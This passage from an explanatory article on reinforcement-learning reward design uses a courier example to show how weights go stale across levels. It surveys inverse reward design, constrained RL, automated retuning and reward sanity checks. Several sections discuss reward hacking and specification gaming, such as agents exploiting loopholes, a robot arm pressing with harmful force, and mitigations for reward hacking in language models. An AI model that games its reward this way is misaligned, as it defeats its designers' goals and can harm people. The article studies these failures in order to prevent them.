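With β = 1 and deductions from 0 to 20, as before, the formula still gives an average of about 6.1, which is in the gap between the two working ranges. That weight is wrong on both levels, even though the designer made no mistake on either. A designer should therefore check whether the ranges overlap before combining them. If they don't, probably either a component is missing or the goal isn't a weighted sum, although the designer may also value hits differently on the two levels.

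### Asking about rewards the designer rejected

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that he regards inverse reward design as an example of an *assistance game*. In such a game, a person and a machine take turns acting towards the person's goal, which the machine has to learn from what the person does. The machine can also ask about the goal instead of waiting for evidence.

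*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best ticket on her test list, a non-stop flight for $7, and doesn't notice that she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design can't detect the omission from her final reward, which reveals only which ticket she likes best, so the program has to ask her about the other tickets.

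In this method, the designer picks the best option from a small set of reward functions. The method selects the set for which the designer's answer should most reduce uncertainty about the goal. In another version, most of the weights are fixed and the designer sets the remaining few.

On level A, the program might present the courier's designer with a choice between a deduction of 1, which produces the reckless crossing, and a deduction of 12, which produces the careful one. The designer chooses 12 because the reckless crossing breaks the hit limit. A weighted sum ranks the careful crossing higher only if the deduction is more than 5, so the candidates shrink to the range from 5 to 10. This range excludes the weight of 4 that the designer wrote and every weight that works on level C. The second studio's designer, who loses four seconds to repairs for each hit, would choose 1. The candidates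 would then shrink to the range from 3.33 to 5, which contains the true rate.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on two problems, choosing flights and finding a way around a grid. After as few as five questions, the method led to better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the small sets were chosen at random. Well-chosen sets did better still. The simulated designers answered using the same formula that the method uses to interpret answers, so the tests can't show how well it would work with real people.

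In one of their experiments, which is relevant to the courier, the true goal included interactions between features, but the questions concerned only weighted sums. The program still inferred the goal well when its model allowed for interactions. When the model was wrongly restricted to weighted sums, the program's uncertainty about the weights became low, but it did badly in new environments. Low uncertainty about the weights is therefore not evidence that the reward has the right form.

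### Looking for levels where the reward fails

Questions about level A can't reveal the value of anything that level A lacks. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and suggest designing new environments to address it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) takes this approach. Its program proposes an environment, the designer revises the reward to work there, and the program updates its candidates and proposes another environment.

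It picks the environment with the highest expected *information gain*, the amount by which the designer's next reward should reduce the uncertainty about the goal. For the courier, suppose all weights from 3.33 to 10 are equally likely and the designer answers perfectly:

| Proposed level | What the candidates favour | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level A with double the distance and hazards | All favour brisk | 0 bits |
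| Level B | Half favour reckless, half brisk | 1 bit |
| Level C | A quarter favour brisk, three quarters careful | 0.81 bits |

The program would propose level B, which is also the level where w = 4 fails. It searches for levels on which the candidate weights disagree rather than directly for failures, but a weight chosen from among the candidates may well be wrong on such a level.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane and whose reward has six components. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than proposing random environments or the most crowded ones. It sometimes proposed nearly empty roads, which a rule based on difficulty would have skipped.

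The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to revise rewards over four rounds, and judged the rewards by seven checks, such as whether the car crashed or left the track. The experts' rewards led to the fewest failed checks when the program had chosen the environments by information gain. In some of those environments, the car had passed every check but narrowly missed another vehicle, and the experts rated its driving as poor. A search for failed checks would not have found these cases.

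In the courier example, such a search can also stop too soon. Once the designer has tuned the reward for level B, only weights from 6.67 to 10 remain. All of them favour the careful crossing on level C, so level C offers no information gain and nothing would lead the program to propose it. But on level C the designer would discover that a weighted sum of time and hits can't express the goal. Adding a few randomly chosen levels would be sensible, because their selection doesn't depend on the candidates being right.

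If the designer does find a missing component, He and Dragan's method can include it and recalculate the candidates from all the rewards received so far.

### The assumed goals and the assumed designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method can't be expected to work unless the candidate reward functions include a reasonable approximation to the true one. If the Lavaland robot received terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would be close to the true reward. For the courier, adding a penalty for hits after the second would put a suitable reward among the candidates, but someone would have to think of adding it.

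Even with a suitable set of candidates, we still have to decide how likely each one was beforehand. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that starting probabilities built for one environment can favour some policies over others in a different one. In the courier's table of information gains, all deductions per hit from 3.33 to 10 are equally likely, so half the candidates favour the brisk crossing on level B. If we instead treat all values of hits per second from 0.1 to 0.3 as equally likely, which covers the same range of candidates, only a quarter do. Planning for the worst candidate avoids this problem because it doesn't use these probabilities.

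The model of the designer can be wrong too. It treats mistakes as random and independent, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns that a wrong assumption about human biases can lead an agent to misunderstand what people want, and examines whether agents could learn the biases from data instead.

The agent may also misjudge which options the designer had. The LessWrong forum post *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* discusses this error. Suppose the designer set w with a slider that stopped at 5. No available setting would have produced the careful crossing, so the choice of 4 is not evidence against a true deduction of 15. A courier that assumes the slider went up to 20 would wrongly rule out 15.

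*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a theoretical example of how much such mismatches can matter. A person who is still learning which of several options is best directs a machine that chooses among them. The person's instructions can convey everything needed for the best possible learning if both use the same code, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the machine decodes them differently.

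### Less planning and narrower caution

All this inference takes a lot of computation. In He and Dragan's method, the number of planning problems in each round is proportional to the number of candidate goals times the number of environments. They could solve these problems in batches because their simulated car has simple, differentiable physics. For an agent that needs a full training run to learn each reward, they call the approach intractable as it stands. Mindermann and colleagues reduce the computation by solving the planning problems for a fixed pool of rewards in advance, so no planning is needed while the designer answers questions.

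Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will stay away from lava, but also from a giant pot of gold. They expected the solution to depend on asking the designer questions.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) applies that suggestion to robots that learn a weighted sum from human input. Its method uses statistical patterns in the input to detect which features a person's teaching left unclear. The robot then corrects its estimate for those features and directs the person's attention to them when it asks for preferences.

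*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the caution but tries to limit it. It proposes planning for the worst reward among those that correlate with the designed one under a reference policy. It warns that too broad a set makes the agent overcautious, so it also considers a version that allows only weighted sums of known features. This should exclude many absurd rewards, but it would not help the courier on level C, where the agent is overcautious because it considers only weighted sums.

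*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the size of learning updates where the designed reward probably differs a lot from the true one, without inferring a goal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that write several answers and keep the one with the highest learned reward. A small network learns to predict the features of familiar answers. A large prediction error marks an answer as unfamiliar, so the system can rely less on that answer's reward. The paper reports that this takes little compute and is effective at reducing reward hacking.

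Unfamiliarity would be a poor guide for the courier, though. Its reckless run on level B takes 40 seconds and incurs 4 hits. Runs of 40 seconds and runs with 4 hits both occurred on level A, so checking each component separately would reveal nothing unusual. Only the time saved per hit is new, and some candidate weights favor that trade while others don't.

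## Constraints, adjustable weights and automated retuning

The courier's designer wants at most 2 hits, but a fixed weight can only set a penalty per hit, and the right penalty differs between levels. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the limit directly and the training program adjusts the penalty. Other methods train agents for many penalty sizes at once, adjust the weights as the agent learns, or search for new weights automatically.

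### How a limit sets the weight

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, an agent maximises one quantity while keeping others within limits. The courier might minimise its average time while averaging no more than 2 hits. A standard way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, applied to tasks modelled on video games. It looks for

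max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where J(π) is the expected total of the main reward, C(π) the expected total of the limited quantity, d the limit, and λ a number called the *multiplier*. At any given λ, the agent trains on an ordinary weighted sum that deducts λ for each hit, so the multiplier plays the part of w. The difference is that the training program keeps changing it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

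where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while the agent stays below it.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1, and the courier retrains fully after every change. On level A it first takes the reckless crossing and gets 4 hits, which is 2 too many, so λ rises to 2. Another reckless round raises it to 4. The courier then takes the brisk crossing with 1 hit, so λ falls to 3 and the courier becomes reckless again. From then on λ cycles through 5, 4 and 3. Each cycle contains two brisk rounds and one reckless one, for an average of exactly 2 hits per round.

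With smaller steps, λ stays close to 3.33, where the brisk and reckless crossings tie. Level B is twice as long, but the designer again specifies only "2 hits". The same procedure cycles λ through 8, 7 and 6 on this level, and smaller steps keep it close to 6.67.

| Level | Multiplier | Best policy with at most 2 hits on average | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.33 | Brisk in two thirds of runs, reckless in one third | 26.7 s |
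| B | 6.67 | Brisk in two thirds of runs, reckless in one third | 53.3 s |
| C (slippery) | 1.67 to 5 | Always brisk | 30 s |
| D (obstructed) | 5 | Careful in half of runs, reckless in half | 30 s |

The multiplier is the number of seconds that one more permitted hit would save. Raising the limit on level A from 2 to 3 would cut the average time by 3.33 seconds, to 23.3. The multiplier depends on the level, so nobody can fix it in advance for all levels.

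The recalculation happens only during training. If the studio ships the level A policy to level B without retraining it, or retrains it with λ frozen at 3.33, the limit has no effect. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) keeps its multiplier fixed and leaves the updating version to future work. It relies instead on an identity, specific to its task, that turns a hard cap on the limited quantity into a guarantee about the true objective. Without a similar identity, a constraint with a fixed multiplier is equivalent to a hand-set weight.

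### Average limits and limits on every run

On level A, the courier's best policy under a limit on average hits uses up its allowance by mixing safe runs with dangerous ones. It takes 4 hits in a third of its runs, and the designer would count every one of those runs as a failure. Roy and colleagues note that an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a best policy that never chooses at random, but a constrained problem may not.

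To limit the hits in every run, the designer has to change what C measures. Let C be 1 for a run with more than 2 hits and 0 for any other run, and set the limit on its average to 0. A policy meets this limit only if none of its runs has more than 2 hits. This rules out the reckless crossing and leaves the brisk crossing as the best policy on all four levels. The improvement on level D comes from the new component, as it did when the designer penalised only the hits after the second.

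A limit of exactly zero has a practical drawback. C(π) − d can then never be negative, so the multiplier can rise after an unlucky run but can never fall. With a limit of 1% of runs, it can rise and fall, and it settles at 10 on level A and 20 on level B, the number of seconds that one reckless run saves on each level. The drawback of this limit is that one run in a hundred is reckless.

### Limits in place of weights in game tasks

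Roy and colleagues first measured how hard it is to enforce constraints with weights. In a small arena, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They gave each constraint a penalty and tried seven penalty sizes, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

With only the marker rule, all seven penalties produced an agent that obeyed it, and many of those agents also navigated well. With the lava rule added, 2 of the 49 combinations of penalties produced an agent that obeyed both rules and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

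They then replaced the penalties with limits. Each limited quantity was an indicator, equal to 1 on any step where the agent showed the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The limit is therefore a share of the agent's time, so a designer can set it to 90% without knowing how large the other rewards are. Agents trained under any single limit met it and solved the task.

With five limits at once, the agent met all of them but never learned to reach the goal, because almost any move towards it broke a limit. When the researchers added a constraint requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, it met every limit and completed the task. It learned faster when the multiplier for this success constraint also scaled up the main reward. In a larger and more realistic game world, an agent with four behavioural limits also succeeded, after up to 50 million steps.

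The comparison somewhat favors the limits. Agents in the weight search trained for 3 million steps, while those with five limits trained for 10 million. The search may also have missed good weights between the seven values on the grid. Still, even if a working combination exists, a designer who can't find it in 343 training runs has a real problem.

These experiments didn't test whether limits carry over to new levels. Roy and colleagues say they focus on environments whose distribution stays fixed, and they mention inverse reward design as an approach to environmental change. The courier's arithmetic gives a reason to expect limits to carry over, but only if the limit itself is part of the goal.

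### Limits that go stale or cannot be met

Limits can go stale for the same reason that weights do. The second studio, whose courier needs four seconds of repairs per hit, could observe one hit per run on level A and set a limit of 1. On level B, that limit would force the courier to take the brisk crossing, which takes 64 seconds including repairs, instead of the reckless one, which takes 56. This studio should keep its weight fixed, because it has a true exchange rate between hits and time but no true limit on hits. The first studio has a true limit but no true exchange rate, so it should keep the limit fixed instead.

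The origin of a limit is a good clue to whether it will still hold when the environment changes. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must cover 2 metres within 10 seconds and keep its torque below a safety limit of 45 newton-metres. If 45 is the most the motors can withstand, the limit applies on any floor, but if someone chose it because a well-behaved robot stayed below it in the laboratory, it may not suit other conditions. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier study that had to set its limits in roughly this second way, by first training an unconstrained agent to see what values were typical.

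A limit may also be impossible to meet on some levels. If every route takes at least 3 hits, C(π) − 2 stays positive and the multiplier grows throughout training. Roy and colleagues tested this by training an agent for 7.5 million steps under a constraint that it never touch the ground, then replacing the constraint with a feasible one. The multiplier grew so large that learning broke down, and the agent didn't recover. They fixed this by rescaling the multipliers so that, together with the weight on the main reward, they always add up to 1. This kept training stable, and the agent could learn normally once the limit became feasible.

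Rescaling can't make an impossible limit possible, but a multiplier that never stops rising is at least a visible warning. With the weight fixed at w = 4, a courier on a level where the limit can't be met would take the highest-scoring route, and there would be no such warning.

### Training for many weights and choosing later

A designer who is unsure of the weights can also postpone choosing them. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* keeps the reward components separate during training. According to Xie and colleagues, some methods produce one policy that adapts to whatever preferences it receives later, and others produce a set of policies covering the possible trade-offs. Both kinds depend on someone eventually supplying the right weights.

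Such a collection would contain all three crossings on levels A, B and C. The designer could compare "30 seconds, 1 hit" with "20 seconds, 4 hits" and pick the brisk crossing each time without thinking about weights. That would avoid stale weights, as long as the designer chooses by outcome. A designer who saves "w = 4" as a preference and applies it to the collection for level B gets the reckless courier again.

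The collection can also be incomplete. A collection of the best policies for every possible weight omits the brisk crossing on level D, because no weight selects it. A method that keeps every crossing that no other crossing beats on both time and hits would include it. But if the method also considers random mixtures of crossings, it excludes the brisk crossing, because the coin toss between careful and reckless beats it on average.

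A collection of trained agents can't account for a quantity that nobody measured, and it applies only to the environments in which those agents trained. A new level requires new training and a new choice of agent, which is practical for a studio with ten levels but not for one that generates a level for every player. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, develops both constraints and a multi-objective method for designing drug molecules, and concludes that reward specification has no universal solution, so designers have to match the tool to the application.

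### Weights that change during training

Xie and colleagues' own method, called MORSE, takes the choice of weights away from the designer. The designer supplies the components and a test of success, which each run either passes or fails. An inner loop trains the policy on the current weighted sum. An outer loop changes the weights in whatever direction should raise the success rate, using the chain rule:

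dJ/dφ = (dJ/dθ) × (dθ/dφ)

Here J is success at the task, θ is the policy's parameters, and φ is the parameters that set the weights. The first factor describes how success depends on the policy, and the second describes how the trained policy responds to the weights.

Following this slope often leads to weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. When the researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker on about 100 random sets of weights, they found many separate peaks in performance across the range of weights. MORSE therefore sometimes jumps to new weights when progress stalls, with a bias toward ones unlike those it has already tried. In a small test, a cart had to balance a pole while moving right. Following the slope succeeded in 30% of cases, and adding regular restarts raised this to 50%, about as good as the best weights from a grid search.

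MORSE performed about as well as weights that experts had tuned by hand on eight robot tasks, including four-legged walking, with two to nine reward components each. Its external measure was the success test, which required the robot to survive, reach its target and keep quantities such as torque within set thresholds. The researchers obtained these thresholds by training a policy on the experts' weights and recording its highest values, so the test itself depended partly on hand-tuning. For a new task, someone would have to set the thresholds another way, and the researchers say people often set them empirically.

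*Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second learning agent as a teacher. The teacher observes recent weights and results, then sets new weights for the helper components of the student's reward. Its reward is the student's main reward, which the student earns only by reaching the target.

A simulated off-road vehicle reached its target in 34% of trials with fixed weights chosen by experts, 77% with the teacher, and 12% with randomly changing weights. For a robot in narrow corridors, the teacher improved success much less, from 80% to 83%. A physical robot succeeded in five out of five trials with the teacher and two out of five with the experts' weights. This result is encouraging, but it comes from very few trials.

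The off-road weights changed considerably as the vehicle learned. The weight on progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, while those on speed and on not stalling rose from 0.52 to 0.65. The final weights suit a vehicle that already drives well, so they may be a poor starting point for training a new one on different terrain. The teacher's reward also does not measure how steeply the vehicle tilts. In simulation, the average pitch was 6.1 degrees, compared with 5.3 under the experts' weights. That increase is small given how many more successes there were, but the teacher's reward would not have penalized a larger one.

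Training language models on several rewards also involves a kind of automatic reweighting. The normalisation methods of Ichihara and colleagues (2025) and Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust how much each reward counts as its spread changes. This can stop one reward from dominating another, but the methods use only the rewards within a group of answers. Without an outside measure, they can't establish which balance people would prefer.

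### Language models that rewrite the reward

Automated reward design goes further by having a language model write the whole reward function. The model proposes several candidates as code, a program trains an agent on each and selects the best by some score, and the model revises it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, introduces a benchmark called BIRD and uses it to compare six such methods on simulated robot tasks. For five of the six, each search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds.

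REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and recombines them, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The other methods were hard to tell apart. Extra rounds helped less and less, probably because later rounds, according to the paper, mostly adjust coefficients. Much of the automated work is therefore the same retuning that designers do by hand.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

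- giving the language model a history of the last four turns;
- summarising the feedback it receives;
- ranking candidates by success at the task;
- using the version of each agent, from any point in its training, that earned most under its own reward.

Reasonable-sounding ideas such as adding reward design tips to the prompt made no clear difference. Two new methods that combined a few simple choices ranked first and second overall.

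Better agents did not necessarily have rewards closer to the benchmark's own. The paper measures the distance between two rewards after removing any shaping. On ten robot-arm tasks with four methods each, the distance from the hand-written reference reward fell significantly between the first and last rounds in 1 of 40 cases and rose in 10. Very different rewards can evidently produce equally good agents, so a successful search is no better evidence of a true exchange rate than successful hand-tuning.

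Retuning this way is practical. The searches on HumanoidBench, the benchmark with simulated humanoids, averaged about 24 hours each on a single high-end graphics processor, so a studio could plausibly run one for each new level. But every search needs a score to pick the winners, and the methods get that score from different sources.

Most of the methods were scored on the humanoid tasks with the benchmark's reference reward, which combines posture, speed and effort. This reward is also hand-designed and has the usual weaknesses. Nine learned walkers and crawlers earned more than 75% of it, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot arm that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well on its reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

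Other methods use a model that can interpret images to judge frames from a video. These methods don't need the reference reward, but force and speed are hard to see. Even human ratings of task completion agreed only weakly with the benchmark score on the care tasks (rank correlation 0.36) and the humanoid tasks (0.26), compared with 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks. The model's ratings were furthest from the benchmark score for the best policies, where distinguishing good from very good matters most in a search.

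Automation reduces the work of retuning, but the designer must still specify the goal correctly in the score used to select the rewards. If a search on level B ranks couriers by delivery time, it will choose a weight that makes them reckless. If it ranks them by time but counts any run with more than 2 hits as a failure, it will choose a weight between 6.67 and 20. The second score would also find working weights on levels A and C, because it includes the designer's whole goal. On level D, a search that changes only w would select the careful 40-second crossing, and its results would not show that a 36-second run within the limit was available.

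### Eight checks on a reward

A designer can find many faults in a reward function without any search. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, which they developed for autonomous driving but which also apply elsewhere. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Fault | What to look for | Example from the courier |
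| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | A bonus for moving towards the exit, with no deduction for moving back |
| Mismatched preferences | People agree that one run is better, and the reward ranks the other higher | Reckless scores above brisk on level B at w = 4 |
| Undesired risk tolerance | A gamble that people would refuse scores as well as a safe option | On level B at w = 4, a two-thirds chance of reckless and one third of careful scores the same as a certain brisk run |
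| Learnable loophole | Trained agents keep doing something bad that the reward encourages | Running back and forth in speed-doubling boots |
| Missing attribute | No component measures an outcome that matters | Damage to a fragile parcel |
| Redundant attributes | Two components measure the same outcome | Separate deductions for hits and for lost health |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to improve trained agents | Choosing w = 4 on the third attempt |
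| Incomplete description | The reward, ending conditions, discount factor or length of a time step is missing from the write-up | A penalty per step, with no record of how long a step lasts |

Most of the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined failed tests in the first three checks. They advise designers who work by trial and error to use observed behaviour only to improve how the reward measures outcomes, or to tune a separate shaping reward.

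The checks on preferences and risk are the most useful to repeat when a level changes. They need a few example runs and some arithmetic, but no training. The last check can also expose a stale weight. For example, if a studio halves the length of a time step but leaves the penalty per step unchanged, the penalty per second doubles.

### Measuring agreement with a ranking

The check on preferences gives a yes or no for each pair of runs. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turns many such comparisons into one number. Someone ranks a set of runs, and the coefficient measures how well the reward's ranking agrees:

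(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that both rank the same way, Q the number they rank in opposite ways, X the number tied only by the reward, and Y the number tied only by the person. Full agreement gives 1 and full disagreement −1. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q).

In the paper's example, a reward gives a car 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash averages 4 points, so it scores above staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked. The other five pairs among these four options are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

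The courier's designer ranks the brisk crossing first, the careful one second and the reckless one last on levels A, B and C. The coefficients, and the crossing a trained courier would take, are:

| Level | w = 4 | w = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33, brisk | 1, brisk |
| B | −0.33, reckless | 0.33, brisk |
| C | 1, brisk | 0.33, careful |

On level A, the courier behaves identically under both weights, but the coefficient differs because w = 4 ranks the reckless crossing above the careful one. A designer who had calculated the coefficient there would have seen the fault that later causes trouble on level B. The designer would still need to check which run ranks first, because training depends on that, while the coefficient counts all pairs of runs equally. At w = 9, for example, the coefficient is 0.33 on both B and C, though the courier behaves as intended on only one of them.

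Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty grid game. Given only the reward functions and a ranking of 12 runs, the practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% with an added chart of the rankings. Their reported workload fell from 3.2 to about 1.9 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long with the coefficient, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times exclude the time needed to produce a ranking.

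The ranking in that study came from the game's success metric, so it contained no human error. In the later Lunar Lander study, an expert judged the runs by eye, and this coefficient helped one group land far more often. Muslimani and colleagues report that it also cut perceived workload by 30%. Since people still made dozens of adjustments, the researchers developed a smooth version of the coefficient that a program can maximise directly. On three standard control tasks, rewards learned this way matched or beat those learned with the usual method.

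Twelve runs may be enough for a check if they show clearly different kinds of behaviour. In the grid game, coefficients from 12 such runs closely tracked those from 1,200. Potential-based shaping does not affect the coefficient, as long as the two runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. But someone has to record and rank runs from the new level, because recalculating the coefficient on the old recordings with the same weights would give the old answer.
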